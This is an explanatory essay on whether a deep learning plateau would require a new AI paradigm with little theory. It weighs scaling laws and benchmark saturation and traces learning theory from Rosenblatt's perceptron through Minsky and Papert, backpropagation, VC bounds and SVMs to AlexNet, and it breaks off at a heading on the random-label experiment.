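# Does a plateau in deep learning mean a new paradigm with unexplored theory?

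## The argument and its terms

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) by training large neural networks on data instead of writing out rules by hand. It underlies most of the AI that people now use, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, image generators and translation software. Engineers know exactly how to train these networks. They know much less about why the trained networks work as well as they do. One line of thought about where this leads has four steps:

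1. Deep learning plateaus: more computing power, data or effort stops buying much improvement.
2. Further progress then needs a new paradigm, a different shared way of building AI systems.
3. A new paradigm begins with little theory, so much of what people had worked out about the old systems stops applying.
4. The gap between what the new systems do and what anyone can explain closes at some speed, and the history of earlier gaps helps to estimate it.

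Forecasts of AI progress depend on the answer. People who doubt that language models can lead to human-level AI often conclude that such AI must be far off because it requires a new paradigm. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* disputes that inference. Alexander expects companies whose progress stalls to spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, after which growth will resume from where it stopped. The lack of theory makes forecasting harder whichever side is right. In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, said that without some fundamental theory it is very hard to know what to expect from these models.

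The answer also matters for safety research, much of which studies current networks. Mechanistic interpretability, for instance, reverse-engineers them into parts and steps that people can understand. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that good test scores can't establish whether a powerful system will keep to its intended objectives outside its training conditions, and that establishing this requires understanding the system. If the successors to current networks are still neural networks trained in roughly the same way, much of what researchers have learned will probably still apply. Otherwise, researchers may have to develop that understanding again for more capable systems.

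### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It is arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) describes an image network in which layers near the input might respond to lines, curves and colours, and later layers combine these into windows, doors or street signs. The network learns these features during training, without anyone programming them in.

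Training needs a loss function, which scores how wrong the network's outputs are. For each parameter one can then compute a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope, then computes the slopes again and repeats:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, a toy network might have one parameter w, compute w times x, and train on a single example in which x is 2 and the right output is 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope of that error is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, w moves up to 1.8 and the error drops to 5.76. Further steps move w towards 3, where the error is zero. Training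 a large network repeats this process with billions of parameters at once.

Training error is a model's error on the examples used to train it, and reducing it is usually the easier part. The goal is a low test error, meaning few mistakes on examples not used in training. MIT Technology Review compares the problem to drawing a line through dots on a chart. A wiggly line can pass through every dot and still miss new ones, which is called overfitting. Fitting the new dots well is called generalization.

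A large language model (LLM) is a neural network with billions of parameters that is first trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This stage, called pretraining, is the broadest. Later stages train the model to follow requests. Developers show it examples of instructions and good replies, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, people or an automatic check rate it, and training adjusts the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. Reasoning models are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

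*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can write down the network, the data, the objective and the update rule exactly, and can record every weight as it changes. Deep learning is still hard to explain because its parts interact in nonlinear ways and nobody has a simple description of natural data such as text or photographs. The theory gap is the difference between what deep learning systems demonstrably do and what anyone can derive, predict or guarantee about them.

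### Three things that can level off

"Plateau" can refer to prediction error, to test scores or to gain per dollar, and one of these can flatten while another keeps moving.

Prediction error is the loss on text that the model has not seen. It falls along a fitted curve, called a scaling law, as models, data and computing power grow. The curve is a power law, so each extra unit of resources reduces the error by less than the one before, as *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) stresses. These diminishing returns were present from the start, so they are weak evidence of a plateau in prediction error. A plateau in this sense should mean that the error stops following the curve and stays above it.

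Test scores flatten for more mundane reasons. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare language models, and found nearly half of them saturated. A benchmark is saturated, in their sense, when the best models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are near the highest score the test allows. If the scores cluster well below that maximum, the benchmark shows stagnation instead. Saturation is not evidence that the models have reached a limit, since the test may just be too easy to measure further progress. Stagnation might be such evidence, though Akhtar and colleagues note that noise or a badly made test can also produce it, and that it can end when a new kind of model arrives. Their index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation because it uses the best score so far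 in place of the highest score possible.

Task scores also do not reliably follow prediction error. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites work on vision and language models in which task scores levelled off while the loss kept improving. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in pretraining loss only 39% of the time.

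Gain per dollar is the sense that investors care about, and it depends on what counts as a gain. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work through a simple case. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the whole. Its chance of finishing H steps is p multiplied by itself H times, so the longest task it completes with success rate s is

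H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 693 steps. Someone who pays for finished tasks would see a tenfold improvement in the length of task the model can complete, while a test of single steps would show a rise of less than one percentage point.

Real models don't meet the formula's assumptions. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier ones were in the context. Larger models could still continue the task for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. The formula is therefore too simple, but short tests can still hide growth in the length of task that models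 can complete.

The same ambiguity arises when a finished model is allowed to work longer on a question. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that on HealthBench, a test of health questions, all six models levelled off within a normal limit of 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On other tests, the result depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its newer Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off on The Last Ones, a long multi-stage test, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have lacked the ability to get further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the stages.

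We therefore can't judge Step 1 until we specify which quantity is supposed to have plateaued. Step 1 is false if prediction error keeps following its established curve and useful work per dollar keeps growing, even if scores on old tests level off near their maximum.

### What counts as a new paradigm

Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its present use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He meant an achievement that a scientific community takes as a model for choosing problems and recognizing solutions, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn separated this narrow sense from a broader one, the whole stock of beliefs, values and techniques that a community shares. The broader sense is closer to what people mean when they call deep learning a paradigm. Most research takes a paradigm for granted and solves the puzzles it supplies.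 When important puzzles remain unsolved for long enough, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, which Kuhn called a crisis.

A crisis does not have to end in a new paradigm. Kuhn also described crises that ordinary research resolves, and crises that end when scientists set the problem aside for a later generation. A stubborn problem may not even cause a crisis. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law could stand because the mistake was in the mathematics used to apply it. A stall in deep learning could likewise end with a repair inside the existing approach, or progress could stop for a generation with nothing to replace the old methods. In either case, step 2 would be false. Kuhn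 also noted that new paradigms often exist in embryo before a crisis has developed far, so the next one in AI could appear before any plateau.

Much of the disagreement about step 2 is about how large a change must be to count as a new paradigm. Kuhn allowed for revolutions within communities of fewer than twenty-five people, and by that standard AI has them often. Dhar counts four paradigms since the 1960s. Expert systems ran on rules that specialists dictated, and stalled because extracting the rules took years. Machine learning found rules in data but needed people to prepare the right features. Deep learning removed most of that labour by working from raw images, sound and text. Large pretrained models then replaced separate systems trained for each task.

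Dhar's last transition was a shift within neural networks. It rests on the transformer, a network design from 2017 that relates every piece of a text to every other piece. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) notes that the transformer reused existing elements of deep learning, including attention, and engineers still train it by gradient descent. A shift away from neural networks would go much deeper. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) contrasts logic-inspired AI, which applies hand-designed rules to symbols that stand for knowledge, with brain-inspired AI, which learns its representations by adjusting connection strengths. Almost none of the daily work in one approach carries over to the other.

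Astral Codex Ten frames this question in terms of a family tree, asking what most recent ancestor a future system will share with today's language models. According to the blog, the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects the new paradigm to replace language models but possibly keep deep learning, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

Step 3 is weaker the later the common ancestor is, because results about gradient descent should still apply to whatever gradient descent trains. Kuhn's history gives the step some support. He wrote that a new paradigm is at first "largely a promise of success", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes how a revolution can leave scientists without an explanation they used to have. AI's record is more mixed. According to Nguyen, symbolic systems let people trace every operation,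 and classical statistical learning developed alongside a theory that gave guarantees about generalization. Deep learning is the case where performance far outpaced understanding, which Nguyen regards as a historical accident that future paradigms may not repeat. Step 3 is false if the next paradigm arrives with its own theory or keeps enough of the old one. It is also much weaker if deep learning has little theory to lose.

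### Four grades of theory

How much theory is "little" depends on what theory is supposed to do. Four grades are worth keeping apart:

- describing a regularity, with a formula that fits the measurements;
- deriving it, by showing that it follows from stated assumptions;
- predicting something that nobody has yet measured;
- guiding design, so that an engineer can choose without trying everything.

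For example, someone who times a playground swing finds that making the chains four times as long doubles the time of each swing. This finding describes a regularity. A physicist derives the same rule from the laws of motion and gravity, assuming small swings and a weight concentrated at one point. Because the derivation includes the strength of gravity, the physicist can also predict, without testing a swing on the Moon, that each swing would take about two and a half times as long there. A clockmaker who wants a pendulum to take one second each way uses the formula as a guide to design and makes the pendulum just under a metre long.

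With the swing, each grade leads to the next, but deep learning has reached some grades without the others. Scaling laws describe how error falls with scale, and companies use them to predict a larger model's error before paying to train it and to decide how to divide computing power between model size and data. Yet no existing framework can reliably derive the steepness of the curves in realistic settings, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. They take comfort from physics and chemistry, where the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm also began as observed regularities and were explained later. The opposite failure is also common. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, complains that theorems about idealized networks, such as those with infinitely wide layers, rarely yield predictions that anyone could check on a real model.

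Prediction by mathematical deduction is stronger than prediction that extends an observed pattern. Nguyen distinguishes the two and notes that in deep learning, most predictions of the second kind hold only in closely related settings. The law of gravity applies to both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit, but a pattern fitted to one family of networks may not hold for the next, which is the situation a new paradigm would create.

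Step 4 is about a gap closing, and the answer there depends on which grade of understanding counts. So does the length of the lag, the years between a method working and people understanding it. Even a single theory can reach different grades many years apart. Newton derived Kepler's laws of planetary motion in the *Principia* itself, but Kuhn records that almost a century passed before Atwood's machine, a device with weights and a pulley, gave the first unequivocal demonstration of Newton's second law.

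Past lags may also vary too much to support an estimate, or research conditions may have changed too much for those lags to apply, for instance because AI systems can now prove theorems. Either would make step 4 false, as would a gap that never closes. Nguyen gives a reason why the gap might never close. Physicists study atoms and planets that stay as they are, whereas AI researchers keep producing new objects to explain, each with its own abilities and failures, so theory can advance every year and still fall further behind.

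## Perceptrons, backpropagation and statistical learning theory, 1957 to 2011

Neural networks had a mathematical theory early on. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, began work on the perceptron in 1957, and by 1962 mathematicians had proved that its training rule would learn any task a perceptron could perform. Over the next fifty years, theory was sometimes ahead of practice and sometimes far behind it, so the period is a fair test of the claim that new ways of building AI start with almost no theory.

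### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The first perceptron machine, the Mark I, filled a room at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. The US Navy had supported the work there since July 1957, according to Rosenblatt (1961). *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes how 400 light sensors fed 512 intermediate units through fixed wires, which Rosenblatt's team connected largely at random. The intermediate units fed eight output units through adjustable connections. Electric motors could raise or lower the weights of these connections. An output unit added up its weighted inputs and fired if the sum reached a threshold.

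Rosenblatt's training rule changed the weights only after a mistake. In modern notation, x is the list of inputs, θ is the list of weights, and y is the right answer, either +1 or −1. The perceptron answers +1 if the weighted sum θ·x is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. After a wrong answer, the rule is

θ ← θ + yx

For example, suppose the weights are (0.2, −0.5), the input is (0.6, 0.8) and the correct output is +1. The weighted sum is 0.12 − 0.40 = −0.28, so the perceptron incorrectly outputs −1. The rule adds the input to the weights, which become (0.8, 0.3), and the sum for the same input rises to 0.72. But a correction for one example can make the output for another wrong, so it isn't obvious that the corrections ever end.

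The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that they do, on one condition: some set of weights must get every example right with room to spare. To measure the room, take such weights, scale them to length 1 and call them u. The margin γ is a number such that y(u·x) is at least γ for every example. If no input is longer than R, then the perceptron makes at most

(R/γ)²

mistakes. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 100 mistakes, whether the perceptron sees a thousand examples or a billion, and whether each example has ten inputs or ten million. A margin ten times smaller raises the limit to 10,000.

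*CS229 Lecture notes* (Ng, 2003) gives the proof in about a page. It starts with all weights at zero and tracks two numbers as the mistakes accumulate. The first is θ·u, which measures how far the weights reach in the direction of u. Each correction adds at least γ to it, so after k mistakes it is at least kγ. The second is the length of θ. The perceptron corrects only when it is wrong, so the correction never points the same way as θ, and it adds at most R² to the squared length. After k mistakes the length is therefore at most R√k. A vector can't reach further in any direction than its own length, so kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)². In the example, both numbers can equal 10 after 100 mistakes. A 101st mistake would require the weights to reach at least 10.1 in the direction of u with a length of at most 10.05, which is impossible.

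Ng credits the bound to Rosenblatt's colleague H. D. Block and to Albert Novikoff, both in 1962. Novikoff's *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* was a report for the Office of Naval Research, which also paid for Rosenblatt's work. The proof that the machine's training works therefore came about five years after the machine itself. Mathematicians who studied systems of linear inequalities had already proved closely related results in 1954, before the machine existed.

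The theorem applies only if some set of weights separates the examples. If none does, the corrections never stop. The theorem also does not show which tasks a perceptron can do.

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford published another training rule in 1960. It adjusts each weight in proportion to the error in the weighted sum, measured before the threshold turns that sum into a yes or a no. The rule amounts to gradient descent on the squared error, and backpropagation later extended the idea to several layers.

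### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out which tasks a perceptron cannot perform. They published part of the analysis in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) and the full analysis in their book *Perceptrons* (1969).

The smallest task that a single unit cannot do is exclusive-or. The two inputs are each 0 or 1, and the unit should fire when exactly one of them is 1. Since (1, 0) and (0, 1) should both make it fire, each weight must reach the threshold by itself. Since (0, 0) should not, the threshold must be above zero. The two weights together then exceed the threshold, so the unit also fires for (1, 1), when it should not. On a graph, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates the two that should make the unit fire from the two that should not.

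A perceptron's intermediate units can get round this because they respond to combinations of inputs. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many sensors the most widely connected intermediate unit needs, and they called this number the order of the perceptron. They were interested in machines that combine many simple local observations, and a machine no longer works that way if one unit needs input from the whole image.

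Parity is the task of telling whether the number of active points in an image is odd or even. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute it only if its order is at least the number of points in the image. Because parity depends only on how many points are active, averaging the weights over all rearrangements of the points still leaves a working perceptron. The weighted sum then becomes a polynomial in the number of active points, with a degree no higher than the order. For an image of N points, this polynomial must change sign N times, once at each step from 0 active points to N, so its degree must be at least N. A perceptron with the Mark I's 400 sensors would thus need a unit connected to all 400, but the Mark I's units could receive at most 40 connections.

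The required order grows without limit with image size for connectedness, the task of telling whether the active points form a single piece. Olazaran describes Minsky and Papert's simpler proof for perceptrons whose intermediate units each take input from only a small patch of the image. The proof uses a figure so long that no patch covers both ends. The figure starts in two pieces, changing either end alone joins them, and changing both ends leaves two pieces again, which is the same pattern as exclusive-or. To classify the first three cases correctly, the perceptron must score the original figure below the threshold, and changing either end alone must add enough to pass it. Changing both ends adds both amounts, so the score is higher still and the perceptron wrongly classifies a figure in two pieces as connected.

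An ordinary computer program does both tasks easily by going through the points one at a time, a comparison Minsky and Papert emphasised. Block replied in 1970 that people also can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. That is a reasonable defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, which is what Rosenblatt wanted, but a weaker defence of it as a useful machine.

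None of these proofs covers networks with two or more layers of adjustable weights. A network can compute exclusive-or with one extra unit that fires only when both inputs are on, and whose connection of weight −2 to the output then cancels their joint contribution. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins had already stated that layered networks could compute any logical function, but nobody had a general rule for training them. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" on that question, and invited others to confirm or reject it.

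### The stall before the book

Two of the three main American groups had given up neural network research before *Perceptrons* came out, although the book is popularly blamed for ending that research. Minsky encouraged this view in 1981 by saying that the book had put a stop to thousands of papers on the subject.

Widrow's group at Stanford tried to train networks with two adjustable layers and reported some small successes in 1962, but never found a general rule for training them. By about 1965 or 1966 the group was moving to adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to remove noise or echoes from a signal. The group's 1960 training rule provably worked for these filters, and engineers later built it into modems and telephone equipment.

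The second group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had built a machine called Minos. SRI acknowledged in a research proposal that good heuristic arguments supported each network structure and training rule but that proofs were usually hard to obtain. It planned to find the best designs by simulation and then concentrate theoretical work on those. Nils Nilsson of the group wrote in 1965 that no efficient rules existed for training all the layers of a layered machine. Charles Rosen, another member, told Olazaran that money was running out and that "it was getting harder to do a little more each time". The group hired a former student of Minsky's and built Shakey, a robot controlled by symbolic AI, which uses hand-written rules.

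Rosenblatt went on working on perceptrons, increasingly isolated, and died in a sailing accident in 1971.

Olazaran interviewed these researchers in 1989, when neural networks were back in fashion and people who had left the field might have preferred to blame a technical obstacle. But Hawkins's review and Nilsson's remarks described the same obstacle in the 1960s. It is harder to say how much the book added. Olazaran argued in a 1996 article that people came to read it as a refutation of all neural networks because symbolic AI researchers were establishing their field and needed to justify its position. Papert, in *One AI or Many?*, compared the standard history to a fairytale in which he had been given a part. The book probably made it harder to return to the subject. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, records that neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks by the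 1980s.

This first test of the claim that a plateau leads to a new paradigm gives a mixed result. The range of tasks that researchers could train a network to do levelled off, and many of them then switched to symbolic AI. But the plateau didn't create symbolic AI, which was already ten years old and had its own successes and better access to digital computers. A change to neural networks, rather than symbolic AI, solved the problem on which the perceptron groups were stuck, and it took another twenty years to catch on.

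### Backpropagation

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described backpropagation in *Nature* in 1986. Others had found the method earlier, including Paul Werbos in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but the 1986 paper made it widely known.

The difficulty with training several layers is to work out how much each hidden unit, meaning a unit between the inputs and the outputs, contributed to a mistake. A threshold makes this hard because a small change in a weight usually changes nothing at all. Rumelhart and colleagues used units whose output rises along a smooth S-shaped curve, so that every small change in a weight has a small effect on the error. Backpropagation computes those effects with the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output and working backwards. The error signal δ of hidden unit j is

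δ(j) = s(j) × Σ w(k,j) δ(k)

where s(j) is the slope of the unit's own curve at its current input, the sum runs over the units k that it feeds, and w(k,j) is the weight of each connection. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two output units through weights of 2 and −1, and their error signals are 0.3 and 0.1. The sum is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the slope of the hidden unit's curve is 0.2, its error signal is 0.1. Multiplying that signal by any input to the unit gives the slope of the loss for the corresponding weight. One backward pass thus provides the whole gradient, and gradient descent does the rest.

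Unlike the perceptron rule, backpropagation had no guarantee of success. Gradient descent can stop in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that their networks rarely got stuck in poor local minima. Other researchers found that the outcome depended heavily on the starting weights, and constructed examples in which training failed even though perfect weights existed. In the mid-1990s, theorists proved that even a single unit with an S-shaped curve, trained on squared error, can have (n/d)^d local minima for n examples with d inputs each, which is ten billion for 100 examples with 10 inputs. Nobody could explain why networks with many such units still trained well enough to be useful.

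### Universal approximation and hard training problems

In 1989 George Cybenko, and independently Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, answered a different question, which was whether layered networks were flexible enough. They proved versions of what people now call the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance ε above zero. There is a network with one hidden layer,

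g(x) = Σ a(j) σ(w(j)·x + b(j))

whose output stays within ε of f everywhere in the region. Here σ is the S-shaped curve, the sum runs over the hidden units, and a, w and b are the adjustable numbers.

It is easy to see why with a single input. If w is large, the S-shaped curve is almost a step. Many small steps, suitably placed and scaled, form a staircase that follows the target curve. On the interval from 0 to 1, a hundred steps can stay within 0.01 of any curve that is nowhere steeper than 1.

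The theorem doesn't limit the number of units, however, which can be enormous. A grid that divides each of ten inputs into a hundred parts has 100¹⁰ cells, or a hundred billion billion. Andrew Barron improved on this in 1993 for functions without too much fine, rapid variation. For those, the squared error falls at least as fast as one over the number of hidden units, whatever the number of inputs, although the constant factor can still be large.

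*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that approximation theory describes what a network can represent before anyone considers training. The universal approximation theorem guaranteed that a solution existed but left open how to find it, while the perceptron theorem guaranteed that training would find a solution if there was one. Neither result dealt with generalization.

Finding weights that fit a list of examples could be very hard, even for a network of three threshold units. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied such a network, with two hidden units and a third that fires only when both of those do. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit all the examples is NP-complete, so a fast method for this problem would also yield fast methods for thousands of others for which nobody has found one. For a single unit the same question is easy, because it amounts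 to solving a set of linear inequalities.

This result is about the worst case, so it doesn't prove that neural networks can't be trained. Real-world data may be much easier to fit than the examples Blum and Rivest constructed. Their result also concerns a network with barely enough units for the task. A network with as many hidden units as training examples can fit almost any set of labels, and finding the output weights takes only some linear algebra. So one way to make training easier was to use a far larger network than the task seemed to need, but statistical learning theory gave people a reason not to.

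### VC dimension and its bound

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the core of statistical learning theory in Moscow in the late 1960s. They wanted to know when good results on training examples are evidence of good results on new ones. A method that can fit any labels, even random ones, will fit the training examples even if there is nothing to learn, so a good fit is informative only if the method could easily have failed to achieve it.

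The VC dimension, named after the two mathematicians, measures this flexibility. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every possible way of labelling the points yes or no, some classifier in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines in a plane can shatter the three corners of a triangle, since a line can produce each of the eight labellings. They can't shatter any set of four points. For example, no line can produce the exclusive-or labelling of the corners of a square. The VC dimension of these lines is therefore 3, and for linear classifiers with n inputs it is n + 1.

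Write d for the VC dimension and n for the number of training examples. A standard form of the bound holds that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √( [d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / n )

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap between training and test error is of order √(d/n), so halving it takes roughly four times as much data. The bound holds for every classifier in the class at once, so it applies to whichever one training selects. It also holds for any data source, as long as the training and test examples are independent draws from it.

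For linear classifiers with 10,000 training examples and a probability of 95%, the formula gives these values:

| Inputs | VC dimension | √(d/n) | Largest gap allowed by the full bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

With ten inputs, a classifier that makes no training errors will probably be wrong on at most 10% of new examples. With a thousand inputs, the guarantee is useless because the error rate it allows is no better than a coin toss. In the last row, the bound is at least 1, so it allows any error rate.

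Eric Baum and David Haussler showed in 1989 that the VC dimension of a neural network with threshold units grows only slightly faster than its number of weights. They suggested as a rule of thumb that a network needs about ten training examples per weight to get 90% of new examples right. A less demanding piece of advice, common in the 1990s, was to never use more parameters than data points.

Strictly, the theory didn't justify that advice. The bound is an upper limit on the gap, so a large bound leaves open whether a network will generalize. Still, it was reasonable to heed the warning, because overfitting was a familiar problem with other flexible methods, such as high-order polynomials. Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat used similar statistical reasoning in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). A flexible model can fit the true pattern closely, but it also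 fits the accidents of its training sample, and suppressing the second effect takes a great deal of data. They concluded that the networks of the day were largely inadequate for hard problems in perception, regardless of hardware.

### Support vector machines

In Vapnik's theory, a classifier with thousands of inputs can learn without the enormous amounts of data the table suggests it needs, provided it is restricted to separators that leave a wide margin. If the input vectors have length at most R and the margin is at least γ, the VC dimension of these separators is at most about (R/γ)² + 1, regardless of the number of inputs. The perceptron theorem uses the same ratio, R/γ. With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and a million inputs, the limit is 101.

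A support vector machine (SVM) puts this into practice by choosing, among all the separators that fit the training examples, the one with the widest margin. In symbols, it finds weights w and an offset b that

minimize ½‖w‖² subject to y(i)(w·x(i) + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

The margin is 1/‖w‖, so the smallest weights give the widest margin. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and standard software finds the same best solution every time. Only the examples at the edge of the margin affect the solution. These are the support vectors that give the method its name.

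This is still a linear classifier, with all the limits that Minsky and Papert described. In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik, then at Bell Labs, removed those limits with a mathematical shortcut called a kernel, which lets the SVM use products of the inputs as extra inputs without computing each one. For example, exclusive-or becomes linear with the product of the two inputs as a third input, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. For an image of 16 by 16 pixels, adding every product of up to three pixels gives about 2.9 million inputs, which would have been impractical to compute and store. But the SVM needs only the dot products between pairs of examples, and if the products are suitably scaled, the dot product of the expanded versions of x and z is (x·z + 1)³, which the computer can calculate from the original 256 pixels.

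Before the margin theory, fitting 2.9 million adjustable weights to a few thousand examples would have looked reckless. The theory gave a reason to think it could work if the margin was wide, and it often did. In 1995, Corinna Cortes and Vapnik added a version of the SVM that tolerates some training errors. They reported error rates of about 4% on handwritten digits from US mail, although the SVM had no built-in knowledge of images. A neural network designed specially for reading digits had made about 5% errors on the same data.

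This is the clearest case in the period of theory guiding design, and the core of the theory was about twenty years older than the kernel machine of 1992. But Vapnik and his colleagues had worked on widest-margin separators since about 1963, before they had the VC theory. The margin argument also had a gap, because the margin isn't known until the data has been seen, and theorists didn't publish a full fix until 1998. In practice the bounds were usually too loose to use as forecasts. People used the theory to decide what kind of machine to build, but they chose the kernel and the tolerance for errors by trying several options on held-back data.

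SVMs also had practical advantages. Training a neural network meant choosing the number of layers and units, the learning rate, the starting weights and when to stop, and each run might produce a different network. An SVM had only two or three settings, and once these were chosen, training had a single solution. SVMs also did well on the data sets of the time, which often had only a few thousand examples. Many researchers left neural networks because SVMs were more convenient and performed as well or better, even though neural networks had not obviously reached a plateau.

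Accounts differ on how unpopular neural networks became. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, they were out of fashion among academics by the 1990s. An account in Communications of the ACM describes them as new and exciting to computer scientists in the mid-1990s but marginal until the 2010s, so the excitement was probably real but limited. They did have commercial success. In 1996, the company NCR put a neural-network digit reader from Bell Labs into its machines for processing bank cheques.

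Machine learning was becoming a recognizable discipline in the same years. Shalizi (2023) dates the formation of its paradigm to about 1985 to 2000, perhaps as narrowly as 1990 to 1995. If that is right, step 3 of the argument fails here, because a worked-out theory of generalization was already available when the paradigm formed, and one of its most successful methods used that theory.

### Breiman's questions

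Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, was unimpressed by much of this theory. In *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS* (the main neural network conference), Breiman (1995) called for "far fewer theorems, less emphasis on faddish stuff, and much more scientific inquiry". He wasn't an enthusiast for neural networks either. On images of healthy and diseased bones, a network at the Mayo Clinic had classified 95% of the test cases correctly, while his own decision-tree method, run without much care, got 96%.

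In the essay, Breiman lists four questions about neural networks that were still largely unanswered. The first is "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" The others are what a network's effective number of parameters is, why backpropagation doesn't end up in a poor local minimum, and when to stop training and keep the current weights.

The theorems of the previous thirty years are relevant to all of these questions but answer none of them. The VC bound gave people reason to expect overfitting, which they often didn't find. A network that starts with small weights and trains only briefly may behave like a much simpler network than its number of weights, the obvious measure of complexity, would suggest. That makes the second question hard to separate from the fourth. The results on local minima and NP-completeness allowed for far worse outcomes than people got.

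Peter Bartlett proved in 1996 that when a network's weights are small, its generalization can depend on their total size rather than their number. His proof adapted the margin argument to neural networks. It helped explain why a large network might generalize, but not why training should produce small weights, and its bounds were still too loose to predict the error of a real network.

By 2000, a simple experiment had also demonstrated the puzzle. Researchers fitted a smooth curve to a small set of noisy points. A polynomial of order 20 followed the training points well but was badly wrong between them. The smallest neural network, with 4 weights, was too rigid to fit the data, but one with 7 weights fitted well, and so did one with 151, about seven times as many weights as there were data points. Breiman's first question was thus open even for networks small enough to train on an ordinary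 computer of the time, and it stayed open for much larger ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) and *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (2024) both return to Breiman's list and find it still relevant almost three decades later.

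## Deep networks that the old theory said should fail, 2012 to 2019

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Its first five guesses all missed the right category for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years most computer vision researchers had switched to similar networks.

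AlexNet had about 60 million parameters and trained on 1.2 million images. The VC bound on the gap between training and test error is of order √(d/n), for VC dimension d and n training examples. For networks of this kind, d is typically at least the number of parameters, so the bound allows a gap of about

√(60,000,000 / 1,200,000) = √50 ≈ 7

A bound of 7 is consistent with any result. Reducing √(d/n) to 0.1 would take six billion images, and even the old rule of thumb of ten examples per weight would require 600 million.

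The bound therefore gave no reason to expect AlexNet to fail. That expectation had other sources, such as Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat's view in 1992 that networks would need their important properties built in by hand. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* calls that view completely wrong in hindsight. AlexNet is not the best evidence for this, because its designers did build in one important property by making the network look for the same small patterns everywhere in the image.

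Krizhevsky and colleagues also worried about overfitting, so they trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images and used dropout, which switches off random units during training. These precautions, called regularization, may have kept the network much simpler than its parameter count suggested. If so, the old theory could still explain its success.

### The random-label experiment

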